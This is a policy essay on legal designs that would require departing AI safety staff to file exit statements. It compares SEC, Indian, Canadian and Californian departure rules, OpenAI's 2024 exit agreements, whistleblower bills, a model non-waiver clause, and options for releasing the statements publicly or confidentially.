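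A legislature could instead create the missing licence, at least for people, by having a regulator approve every head of safety. That would make it harder for a company to replace a stubborn head of safety with a figurehead. But the regulator would need staff able to judge the candidates, and two months is a long time to wait for a decision in an industry where a company may release several models a year. The UK now plans to let some senior appointments go ahead on notification alone. For AI, it would be simpler to start with notification and have the developer name its head of safety, list that person's powers and report any change within days.

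## Letting the leaver speak and requiring the company to reply

Form U5 gives a departing broker little opportunity to respond to the firm, and a UK firm does not have to show former employees the references it writes about them. Some other laws put the departing person's own account on file. The table compares four of these laws.

| Duty | Who writes first | Deadline | Recipient | Sanction | Evidence of use |
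|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company directors | The company, unless the director has already sent a letter | Four business days, then two to file the director's reply | The public, through the SEC | SEC enforcement, which is rare | 4 of 3,825 resignation filings disclosed a disagreement |
| Senior managers in India | The leaver, in a resignation letter | Seven days after the resignation takes effect | The public, through the stock exchange | The exchange can query a filing | Individual filings, some with very general reasons |
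| Insurers' actuaries in Canada | The actuary | None for the statement, but the successor need wait only 15 days for it | The insurer's directors and its supervisor | The successor's appointment is void if they never asked for the statement | No known published count |
| Police officers in California | The police agency | Ten days to report the departure | A state commission | Perjury, for a false affidavit | No known published count of officers' responses |

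### When the company decides whether there was a disagreement

A US listed company announces a director's departure on Form 8-K, the same form it uses to announce a change of auditor. Item 5.02(a) of the form applies if the director resigned because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies, or practices" and an executive officer knew about it. The company must briefly describe the disagreement and give the director a copy of the disclosure no later than the day it files. The director can then write a letter saying whether they agree, and the company must file that letter too. Jessica Lochmann Allen writes that the company must also file any letter the director has already sent about the resignation, so a director who explains the dispute in a resignation letter can get that explanation published word for word.

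If there was no disagreement, the company reports the resignation under Item 5.02(b) and doesn't have to give reasons. But the company chooses which item to file under, so in practice it also chooses whether the director gets a formal chance to respond.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007) shows how this can go wrong. In May 2006, HP's board learned that an internal investigation had identified a director as the source of press leaks. Thomas Perkins, another director, objected that the chairman should have handled the matter privately. When the board voted to ask the director identified as the leaker to resign, Perkins objected again, resigned and walked out. HP announced his resignation in a press release the next day and filed its Form 8-K on 22 May, but neither document mentioned the dispute. HP had concluded, on legal advice, that he had disagreed with the chairman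 and not with the company.

The SEC rejected that distinction. HP said more only on 6 September, 107 days after the first filing, when Perkins and SEC staff had begun to question it. *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe* (Parloff, 2007) reports that the SEC ordered HP not to break the rule again but imposed no fine, and that HP admitted no wrongdoing. SEC staff later turned the decision into general guidance, which the accounting firm PwC reproduces. An AI company could easily try the same argument by saying that a researcher fell out with the head of research but had no disagreement with the company.

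Companies rarely report disagreements under this rule. Eckstein and Granov's *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* covers 3,825 filings about departing directors and senior executives at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024. Only four, covering 12 people, disclosed a disagreement. The rate for directors alone must be somewhat higher, because the total includes executives, whose disagreements companies don't have to disclose. An earlier study cited in the paper found a rate of 1.6% for 2004 to 2012. Many directors leave without any quarrel, so a low rate does not by itself show that companies are hiding disputes.

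Eckstein and Granov offer a few cases where companies may have left a disagreement out of their filings. Meta reported in 2022 that Peter Thiel would not stand for re-election to its board. The press later reported that he had clashed with Mark Zuckerberg over spending on virtual reality, although this does not establish why he left. Tesla's chief accounting officer, Dave Morton, resigned in 2018 after less than a month, and Tesla's filing mentioned no disagreement. Later reports said he was frustrated that executives had not listened to his concerns about taking the company private. Item 5.02(a) covers directors, so it did not apply to Morton, who was an officer, and it would not apply to most heads of safety.

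The four filings that disclosed a disagreement varied in how much they revealed. Bio-Rad Laboratories reported that four directors had disagreed with management over "executive personnel and corporate governance matters", but neither the company nor the directors gave details. Steven Shulman's letter to Walgreens was more useful because a regulator could check his account against the minutes. He wrote that the company had decided he did not count as an independent director and had then kept him out of several board meetings.

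### When the leaver writes first

India reverses the order. When a senior manager, compliance officer or director resigns from a listed company, India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires the company to send its stock exchange the resignation letter "along with detailed reasons for resignation" as the person gave them, according to Taxmann's *SEBI Compliance Unveiled*. When SEBI introduced the rule in 2023, it gave companies seven days from the date the resignation took effect.

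The rule covers compliance officers, whose job is more like a safety researcher's than a director's job is. The exchanges also appear to check some of the filings. *Revised intimation for Resignation of Ms. Monika Joshi* is a company's second filing about a compliance officer who resigned in November 2023. The company submitted it, with her letter enclosed, after the exchange emailed the following March, presumably because the first filing lacked the letter.

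But a stock exchange that requires a resignation letter can't make it informative. According to *Cessation of KMP* (2023), a senior vice-president for regulatory affairs resigned to explore new ventures. That may be the whole truth, but someone might also write it after a bitter dispute, knowing that investors and future employers would read it. A resignation letter is also a poor place for candour because the writer may still be negotiating severance with its recipient. Someone the company dismisses may never write one.

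Canada's *Insurance Companies Act* (1991) requires the actuary of every life or general insurer, who estimates how much the insurer will have to pay out in claims, to explain their departure if they resign or the directors remove them. The actuary does this in a written statement, separate from any resignation letter, to the directors and to the Superintendent, the federal official who supervises insurers. The statement must give the circumstances of a resignation and the reasons for it, or the actuary's own opinion of why the directors removed them.

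The successor has to ask for this statement before accepting the job, or the appointment is void. If no reply comes within 15 days, the successor can accept the job without it. A new actuary therefore has a good chance of learning about a dispute before becoming responsible for the same numbers, and an insurer can't easily replace a difficult actuary with someone who doesn't know about it.

The Act also protects a former actuary who makes the statement in good faith from liability for damages over it. While still in the job, the actuary must report serious financial problems that need correcting to the chief executive and chief financial officer, with a copy to the directors, and must tell the Superintendent if nobody takes suitable action. So the Superintendent may already know the reason when an actuary resigns in protest.

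This is probably the best model for a head of AI safety, but its penalty, a void appointment, would need changing. An insurer needs a validly appointed actuary to value its liabilities, so a void appointment causes it real trouble. An AI company would lose little if a law voided its new head of safety's appointment, since no law requires it to have one. A legislature could instead refuse to recognise any safety assessment that the new head signed before asking for the predecessor's statement. That would matter to a company that needed the assessment to release a model.

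### Asking whether the exit was part of a deal

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 2* (2021) set reporting rules for police departures as part of a system for removing officers' certification. Since 2023, a police agency has had ten days to tell a state commission that an officer has left. It must also submit an affidavit, signed under penalty of perjury, that gives the reason and states whether the departure was part of a settlement of any charge or investigation. Every officer who leaves can respond by sending the commission their own account of the facts.

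A California police officer can contest the agency's account of their exit even if the chief writes "resigned", whereas HP could deny Perkins a formal right of reply by treating his departure as routine. The next police agency that wants to hire the officer must also ask the commission why they left.

The settlement question is useful because a department might agree to drop an investigation if an officer leaves quietly, and both sides could then truthfully call the exit a resignation. The question apparently did not end these deals. The California Legislature's *AB-1388 Law enforcement* (2025) bars agreements that require an agency to conceal misconduct records, stop an investigation or reach a particular finding. It makes those terms void and opens the agreements to public inspection.

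For AI developers, a drafter should keep the question narrow. Severance is common, so a company that had to disclose every exit involving a payment might answer "yes" for half its leavers. A more informative question would be whether the company settled a complaint, ended an investigation or paid the person in return for a promise about what they would say.

### Who should write first

Suppose the head of cyber testing at an AI company objects in writing on 3 March when managers cut a test from six weeks to two. On 10 March the company starts reviewing whether she sent a confidential file to an outside evaluator. She resigns on 20 March.

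Whoever writes first chooses the subject and puts the other on the defensive. If the company writes first, it might truthfully report that she resigned during a review of her handling of confidential files. She'll then have to spend much of her reply explaining why she was allowed to send the file, and her complaint about the test may look like an excuse. If she writes first, she might truthfully report that she resigned after the company cut a safety test by two-thirds. The company will then defend the shorter test, and it may look vindictive if it mentions the review at all.

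In a sealed exchange, the leaver and the company each send the regulator an account by the same deadline, without seeing the other's. The regulator then shows each side the other's account and asks for a response. The regulator therefore learns about both the test and the file at the start, and neither side has to use its opening statement to answer an accusation.

Sealing the accounts also makes it riskier for the company to leave things out. Suppose the form asks about four embarrassing events, and the leaver can prove two of them. If the company reads her statement first, it can admit those two and conceal the others. If it has to guess at random which two are safe to conceal, it will be right only one time in six. In practice its odds will be better, because her emails and meetings give it a fair idea of what she knows, but it can't be sure which documents she remembers or whom she has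 talked to. The same uncertainty discourages a leaver from exaggerating.

Sealed exchange has some drawbacks. A leaver without a lawyer has to write before knowing what the company alleges, so she should be able to raise new facts in her response. The two accounts may also cover different events, which makes the second round essential, and that round adds several weeks. Most departures don't need a second round, so the regulator could run it only when one side reports a safety objection, a disciplinary matter or a settlement, and file the rest.

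Until the deadline, the regulator should not tell either side whether the other has filed, because a company that knew the leaver had stayed silent could safely say less. If the leaver does stay silent, she should still receive the company's filing and have a chance to correct it. Ten business days for the first round and fifteen for the second would be reasonable, with extensions for illness.

### A right or a duty?

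The US and Californian rules let the leaver respond, while Canada's rule requires the actuary to write. For AI, the choice between allowing and requiring a response matters most for people who have something important to report and good reasons not to.

If exit statements are voluntary, colleagues and future employers will see making one as a hostile act, because the leaver chose to complain. If everyone has to file one, a researcher can truthfully say that the law required it, and a missing statement suggests late paperwork rather than that something is wrong. A duty also makes it harder for companies to buy silence, because they would be paying the leaver to break the law rather than to give up a right.

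The record of Item 5.02(a) gives some support to this view. Eckstein and Granov think directors stay quiet because they fear for their reputations, have friends on the board and own shares that would lose value. Two 2013 Delaware court decisions also left directors worried that resigning in protest could expose them to personal lawsuits. AI researchers have similar worries about shares and future jobs, though they don't owe shareholders the same duties as directors. To counter directors' silence, Eckstein and Granov propose requiring every departing director or officer to sign the company's disclosure or file one that contradicts it. If the company omitted something important and the leaver kept quiet, the SEC could penalise both.

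The first argument against forcing leavers to speak is that it limits their freedom. A person may leave because of illness, divorce or exhaustion, and the state has no good reason to make them explain that. Even someone who leaves over safety concerns may prefer to raise them through friends still at the company. In the United States, a law that forced ordinary employees to explain their resignations would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

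A duty to disclose also doesn't remove the risk of reprisals, because the head of a rival laboratory who reads a damaging statement may not care that the law required it. The leaver's easiest protection is to give an empty answer, such as the mention of new ventures in the Indian filing.

A false statement of "no disagreement" can be worse than no statement. Suppose four of the 24 covered people who leave a company in a year have a serious objection that the company never resolved. If statements are voluntary, perhaps one of the four writes. If they are compulsory, perhaps two write candidly and the other two put "no disagreement". The regulator learns of one more problem but also receives two false denials. If one of those two people speaks out a year later, the company can produce the signed form to contradict them. These numbers are assumptions, but Eckstein and Granov acknowledge that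 people who have signed off on a misleading account will be reluctant to expose themselves by correcting it. They suggest rewards or lighter penalties for those who do.

I think the best solution is to divide leavers by seniority. People in a few named posts, such as the head of safety and the head of dangerous-capability testing, should have a duty to write. They can accept this duty when they take the job, as actuaries do, and their knowledge is hard to replace. Everyone else in a covered role should have a right to do so. The regulator should contact each of them directly, at a private address, so they don't have to rely on the company to tell them about this right.

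The duty should cover only what safety objections the person raised, who received them, what happened next, and whether the exit was part of a settlement. It should leave out personal reasons and general views about AI. A head of safety who refuses to file should face a fine, but one who corrects a false or incomplete statement within two years should face no penalty for the original. Anyone who writes a statement in good faith should have the protection from damages that Canada provides.

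A company could still pay a junior researcher to promise not to use the right, unless the law makes that promise unenforceable. Some junior researchers will also know more about a particular test than the head of safety does. But they would not necessarily answer a compulsory form truthfully, and the form would burden many people who have nothing to report.

### What a useful reply contains

A company can reply to a detailed complaint with a general statement about its commitment to safety. To prevent this, the leaver should number each factual claim, and the company should have to admit, deny or qualify each one. Rule 8 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure similarly requires a defendant to respond to each allegation, and courts generally treat any allegation the defendant doesn't deny as admitted.

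For the head of cyber testing, the exchange might contain these claims and replies.

| Claim | Reply the regulator should reject | Reply the regulator should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1. On 3 March I told the head of research in writing that two weeks was too short | We welcome feedback from all staff | *Admit.* Message of 3 March |
| 2. He cut the test to meet the launch date | We dispute this characterisation | *Qualify.* The launch date was one reason. An outside firm had already completed part of the test. Planning notes of 2 March and the firm's report |
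| 3. Nobody told the board | The board receives regular safety updates | *Deny.* The board's safety committee discussed the change on 9 March. Agenda and slides |

The accepted replies, if true, make the company look better than the rejected ones. They also give the regulator a short list of documents to request. If the slides for 9 March don't mention the test, the regulator can prove that the company made a false statement. The company should have to preserve every document it names, along with anything it found that contradicts its reply.

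"Qualify" is the option most open to abuse, since a company could qualify everything. A company that qualifies a claim should have to state which part is true and which part is wrong. If it can't find out whether a claim is true, for instance because the conversation was private and the manager has also left, it should say whom it asked and which records it searched. If it ignores a claim, the regulator should be able to treat the claim as true when deciding whether to inspect, but not when deciding whether to impose a penalty.

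HP's legal argument would have helped it much less if it had been required to reply claim by claim. Perkins could have stated that he objected to the board's handling of the leak and resigned when it voted, and HP would have had to admit this however it interpreted the word "disagreement".

The law should also limit the leaver's claims, because someone with a grievance could make the company answer hundreds of them. It might allow ten, each describing a specific event in at most 150 words. "Management doesn't care about safety" would not qualify, because having the company admit or deny it would not help an inspector.

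Finally, a member of the board should sign the reply. A board member who must sign has to read the objection, which may never have reached the board while the leaver worked there. The signer should be a non-executive director who had no part in the disputed decision. At HP, this rule would have excluded the chairman, whose handling of the leak was the subject of the dispute.

Companies may object that an outside director knows little about a testing schedule and will sign whatever the lawyers draft, and some directors will. The form could make that harder by requiring the director to list the employees they spoke to and state whether they offered to speak to the leaver. The regulator could easily detect a false answer by calling those employees and the leaver.

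## Keeping confidentiality agreements from silencing the statement

A right to make a statement is little use to departing staff who have already signed it away. OpenAI's exit paperwork showed in 2024 how easily a company can get staff to do this.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI gave departing employees a contract with broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. Those who refused to sign risked losing company equity they had already earned. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the terms would have stopped them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of public facts.

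Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He was probably not alone. The law firm KKC, in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, describes anonymous clients who gave up equity to speak freely, or who broke agreements without knowing that the agreements were illegal. KKC campaigns for new legislation, so it has an interest in these accounts.

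After news of the terms broke in May 2024, OpenAI quickly apologised and promised to remove them from future contracts. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk or using vested pay to punish it.

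Lawyers for OpenAI employees also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke its rule against contracts that keep people from reporting securities violations. They had to present an AI safety dispute as a securities matter because no federal law dealt with silence about AI risks.

The non-disparagement terms would have restricted an exit statement the most. A lifelong ban on criticism would have prohibited Kokotajlo from writing that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, and Jan Leike from complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products. An agreement limited to confidential information would not have stopped Kokotajlo, because he revealed no secret. OpenAI's promise to drop the terms does not bind other developers, and as LawAI points out, US law still generally lets employers write such contracts.

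### Four separate barriers

A law that deals only with NDAs would leave other ways to silence departing staff. The table lists four barriers, each of which needs its own legal tool.

| Barrier | How it can stop a statement | Legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure agreement | Treats most of what the person learned at work as confidential | Void the agreement as far as it covers the statement, and penalise companies that impose it |
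| Non-disparagement clause | Forbids criticism, even when it reveals nothing confidential | Void it in the same way, and state that the protection covers opinions |
| Trade-secret law | Exposes the person to a lawsuit or prosecution, whatever they have signed | Give immunity for statements sent to a named recipient |
| Money that depends on silence | Makes speaking expensive without forbidding it | Ban the condition, and compensate the person for lost equity as well as lost salary |

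The first two barriers are contract terms, which a legislature can void. But trade-secret law comes from statutes, so a leaver whose NDA is void could still be sued for revealing how a model works.

Money is the hardest barrier to remove because AI companies pay staff so much in shares. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the federal bill of that name, cites self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. Most leading developers are private companies, so their staff can't sell shares on a stock exchange. They often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for employees to sell and controls who may take part. A former researcher can therefore own millions of dollars in shares and still need the company's goodwill to pay a mortgage. Severance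 creates a similar problem on a smaller scale, and so do unvested shares that the company could let a leaver keep.

### What existing law protects

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 is the strongest existing tool against contracts that silence people. It bars anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against a company for imposing such an agreement even if nobody kept quiet because of it. It brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 fiscal year, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

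But the rule protects only communications with the SEC about securities. A researcher who thinks a test was too short would have to argue that the company had misled its investors about the test. That argument may be possible if the company advertised its testing when it raised money, but few researchers would know how to make it.

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". An exit statement often won't qualify, because the conduct it describes may be dangerous but legal. This could be true, for example, if the head of cyber testing reports that managers cut a test from six weeks to two.

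California goes further in some respects. Its general whistleblower law bars employers from adopting policies that prevent staff from reporting legal violations. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees (staff who manage critical safety risks) from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. It also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53.

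If the developer has broken no law, however, the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that gives terrorists effective help with conventional explosives, an example LawAI gave before SB 53 passed, would probably fall outside the list however many people it threatened. Escape from control is on the list, but an employee who had foreseen the July attack on Hugging Face might have had trouble showing that the attack risked that many casualties or that much damage.

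New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, has a lower threshold. It protects current and former employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law is being broken. They must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states, but LawAI quotes an Illinois statute with a very similar standard. New York's law mainly protects against retaliation, so a former employee who signed a strict NDA might still need a court to decide whether the law overrides the NDA.

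The European Union's Whistleblower Directive deals with contracts more directly. Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the Directive's rights. Article 21 protects people from liability for breaking a confidentiality restriction if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Directive to breaches of the Act since August 2026. The person still has to report a breach, but this is less of an obstacle than in the United States. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so a skipped test may itself be a breach.

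The EU's ban on waivers is worth copying almost word for word in an exit-disclosure duty, but I would leave out its requirement of a breach, because many departing staff will have a disagreement to report without being able to say which rule the company broke.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is the most developed federal proposal in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would prohibit retaliation against people who report AI dangers, but it would not require anyone to report them when leaving.

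The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an "employer" as anyone who pays them for their work, so it applies to small companies as well as frontier developers. It does not cover outside evaluators whom the developer doesn't pay.

A covered person could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The person needs only to reasonably believe that the problem exists.

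Federal employees have had protection under the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades. The standard excludes a vague worry that AI could go wrong, but it doesn't require a particular number of likely deaths. A statement that a named model could help an amateur attack a water company would have a good chance of qualifying if it included the test that showed this. Josh Engels's fear of immense harm within five years probably would not qualify, because it identified no particular danger.

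The bill would protect reports to the attorney general, a regulatory or law-enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or stop the problem. It does not list journalists, outside evaluators or the public as recipients.

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. They would have to show that the report contributed to the company's action, but not that it was the only cause. If the department had not reached a final decision after 180 days, they could sue in a federal court and ask for a jury. A successful complainant would get:

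- reinstatement with the same seniority;
- double back pay, with interest;
- compensation for other losses, including legal costs;
- any other remedy the department or court thought appropriate.

Under Section 3(c), no contract, policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, and a company could not force the person into arbitration before they sought relief. Gitau and colleagues read this as preventing a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who has made a protected report. That is probably the intention, but the section does not mention NDAs. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", so a company could argue that a report containing trade secrets was unlawful and therefore unprotected. An exit-disclosure law should settle both points explicitly.

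The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. To avoid the slow committee process, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them.

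In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He did not succeed, since the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. If neither measure passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

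### What critics would change

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but list a dozen amendments. Several would matter a great deal to someone writing an exit statement.

Their most important criticism is that the ban on waivers helps a person who has already spoken and is defending a lawsuit, but does little for someone who reads a frightening contract and decides to say nothing. In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that broad NDAs deter people even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The critics therefore want a version of Rule 21F-17 for AI, which would make it illegal to impose such a contract.

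They also want to delete "failure to appropriately respond", because a whistleblower might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Suppose the company tells the head of cyber testing that an outside firm had already done part of the shortened test. The company could call that an appropriate response, and her protection would depend on the question she had raised. The bill's reasonable-belief standard reduces this problem, since she could be wrong about the response and still be protected, but she might need a court to decide whether her belief was reasonable.

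The bill also leaves unclear whether the back pay it doubles includes equity, and a California court has held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. If an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, is out of work for a year, doubling only her salary would give her about $557,000, which is what she would have earned anyway. Doubling her equity as well would give her about $1.1 million. A court might award some of the difference as compensation, but she could not count on that when deciding whether to speak. Even the larger sum might not help someone whose main loss was vested shares that the company refused to let her sell.

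Another proposal would presume retaliation whenever a company acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show otherwise. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. The presumption would have required OpenAI to produce its evidence, though it would not by itself have established who was right. For exit statements, the 90 days should run from the internal objection as well as from the filing, because the company has usually acted by the time a leaver files.

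The remaining amendments include protection for outside evaluators with access to unreleased models and for employees whose visas depend on the company. These employees have more to fear from a dispute than citizens do, because they may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. Gitau and colleagues would let them stay and work for up to two years while their complaints were pending. They would also let the government fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine per violation would be $50 million, nearly three times the $18 million SEC penalty.

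### A model clause

Unlike a general whistleblower law, an exit-disclosure law protects only one document sent to one recipient. It can therefore be stricter about contracts without voiding every confidentiality agreement in the industry. The following clause combines the Rule 21F-17 approach with the EU's ban on waivers.

1. A term in any contract, policy or settlement has no effect if it prevents, restricts or penalises a leaver's statement, or requires the leaver to show the statement to the company before filing it. This applies whichever country's or state's law governs the contract.
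2. A developer must not propose, keep or threaten to enforce such a term, even if nobody relies on it. Within 30 days of this law taking effect, the developer must write to everyone who has signed one and tell them that it does not apply to a leaver's statement.
3. A developer must not make severance, vesting, the right to keep or sell shares, or any other benefit depend on whether a person files a statement or on what it contains. It must put any severance offer in writing before the statement is due, and must not reduce or withdraw the offer because of the statement.
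4. A person who sends a statement in good faith to the designated regulator, or consults a lawyer about it, is not liable for doing so under contract, trade-secret or defamation law. This immunity does not cover claims the person knows to be false, or copies sent to anyone else.
5. A statement may identify models, tests, safeguards, decisions and documents, and may describe a test result as far as necessary to explain the objection. It must not contain model weights, source code, passwords, or instructions for causing serious harm or defeating a safeguard. If such material is relevant, the leaver must describe it in general terms and say where the company keeps it, so that the regulator can obtain it from the company.
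6. The regulator must provide a secure channel for statements, restrict access to named officials and record each time one of them opens a file. If a statement contains material that paragraph 5 forbids, the regulator must move that material to restricted storage. A leaver who included it by honest mistake keeps the immunity in paragraph 4.

Paragraph 1 leaves the rest of an NDA in force. A company could still sue a former employee who gave its training methods to a competitor. It could also enforce a non-disparagement clause against one who criticized it in a newspaper essay, unless another law forbade that. Some supporters of the Right to Warn letter would find this too weak, but a legislature can pass the narrow protection without first deciding whether to protect public criticism.

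Paragraph 3 needs care because companies have good reasons to offer severance. The clause allows an ordinary settlement, such as paying the head of cyber testing $200,000 to give up any claim for unfair dismissal. The company could not offer her another $100,000 on condition that her statement recorded no unresolved objection. It also could not exclude her from next year's tender offer because of what she wrote, though it could exclude all former employees for reasons unrelated to their statements.

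A company could still evade the paragraph with hints. A manager might tell a departing employee, without putting it in writing, that the company "looks after people who leave on good terms". Setting the severance offer before the statement is due removes some of that leverage, but tender offers may come years later. The regulator could ask each developer for a yearly list of the former covered staff it allowed to sell shares and those it refused. If a company refused most of the people who had filed objections, it would have to explain why.

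Paragraph 4 works best in a federal law. A state can grant immunity from its own contract and trade-secret law, but it can't cancel a claim under the federal trade-secret statute. If a state adopted the clause, departing staff would have to rely more on paragraph 5, because a statement that identifies where a secret is kept, without revealing it, gives the company much less to sue over.

### Could exit statements leak model secrets?

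Developers can reasonably worry that a law encouraging researchers to write about weak safeguards would create documents that spies and criminals want to read. LawAI warns that an overly broad whistleblower law would let companies obtain rivals' trade secrets by poaching their staff, and that publicly disclosing a dangerous ability could help others reproduce it. The model clause reduces the poaching risk by protecting statements sent only to the regulator. Details of a dangerous ability could still leak, because governments also suffer break-ins, and a regulator holding complaints about several developers could be a more attractive target than any single developer.

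A regulator mostly needs non-technical details. The dates, names and file locations in a complaint from the head of cyber testing would not help anyone build or attack a model. If she also found that the model could break into a certain kind of industrial controller, she could report this without naming the controller or describing the attack. She could write that the 2 March test showed an ability the company had denied in its risk report, and cite the test's file number.

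A statement also adds less risk than it seems to, because the leaver already knows the secret. She may be about to take it to a competitor, where only her contract and her conscience would stop her from using it. The extra risk comes from the written copy and the officials who read it, and the regulator can reduce it with secure storage and short access lists. LawAI similarly argues that a formal government channel could partly answer companies' concerns about trade secrets, especially if it were the only legally protected route.

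The objection is strongest when the secret is the security weakness itself. A thief would value knowing that the company's monitoring system does not detect copied model weights, but a regulator can't assess the complaint without that fact. Paragraph 5 would allow the leaver to report only that the system failed an internal test, with the date and the location of the results, but even that would show an intruder where to look. For statements about unrepaired security flaws, the regulator should take the details in person or by a secure call, keep them off its ordinary network, and promptly tell the company's security chief so that the company can repair the flaw. The warning should describe the flaw without naming the leaver, although in a small team the company may guess who reported it.

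Developers should not be allowed to remove confidential information from a statement before the regulator reads it. A developer with that power would have a strong incentive to mark embarrassing passages as confidential, and the regulator could not check what was missing. Instead, when the developer later receives the statement in order to reply, it can ask the regulator to move particular passages into restricted storage. The regulator would then know what the developer wanted to restrict and could demand a reason.

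## Choosing public, confidential or delayed release

The model clause on confidentiality agreements protects a statement only if the leaver sends it to a regulator. Auditors' letters, by contrast, are published on the SEC's website. A legislature could also take a middle option by requiring the company to announce quickly only that someone has left, keeping both the company's and the leaver's accounts confidential, and releasing more only if later events justify it.

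### What each route gains and loses

Immediate publication improves accountability the most, because journalists, investors and former colleagues can compare the company's account with what they know. But people may be less candid on a form they know will be public, and US companies' public filings about departing directors rarely mention a disagreement. A public filing also has to leave out details that an inspector would want, such as which safeguard failed.

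A confidential filing keeps the accounts away from rivals, investors and future employers. That ought to make both sides more candid, but the closest model, the Canadian actuary's statement to the insurance supervisor, has no published record of results. Confidentiality also lets a regulator ignore what it receives without anyone noticing. California's attorney general used to require charities to file lists of their major donors in confidence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court relied on a trial court's findings that the office could not show a single case in which collecting the lists in advance had helped an investigation, and that it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online.

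Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue for a form of staged release of information about models that developers use internally. Developers would publish high-level summaries and send sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels. Some facts could become public after a short delay. Delay works well for commercial secrets, which lose much of their value once a model is on sale. It offers less protection to a manager accused of ignoring a warning, who may be looking for a job when the accusation becomes public.

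| Test | Immediate publication | Confidential filing | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Low, since future employers and investors can read everything | Probably higher, if both sides trust the regulator | In between, since both sides will write with later release in mind |
| Public accountability | High for the departure, low for the reasons if the wording is boilerplate | None, unless the regulator reports on its work | The public knows that someone left and can ask what the regulator did |
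| Security | The company has to remove details an inspector needs | The regulator becomes a target for intruders | As for a confidential filing, with a further risk when the regulator edits material for release |
| Fairness to named people | Accusations appear before anyone has checked them | Both sides can correct the file in private | The regulator can publish only what it has checked |
| Risk that the regulator does nothing | Moderate, since journalists can follow up | High | Lower, if the law sets a point at which it must act |

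### Who could receive the filings now

The confidential and staged routes both need a regulator that can follow up. The table shows the main candidates as of the end of 2026. The reporting deadlines for California and the EU come from Kodama and Chen.

| Body | What it receives | Can it compel an answer or inspect? | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Reports of serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Yes. It can demand documents, test a model and seek fines | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
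| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of risk from internal use every three months | SB 53 gives it no power to inspect | No known figure for AI work |
| California attorney general | Reports from covered employees | Yes, in an investigation. The office can issue subpoenas and sue | No known figure for AI work |
| New York's office under the RAISE Act, in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | It can make rules, but the state attorney general brings penalty cases | No known figure |
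| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Access to models by agreement with developers | No | No reliable current figure |
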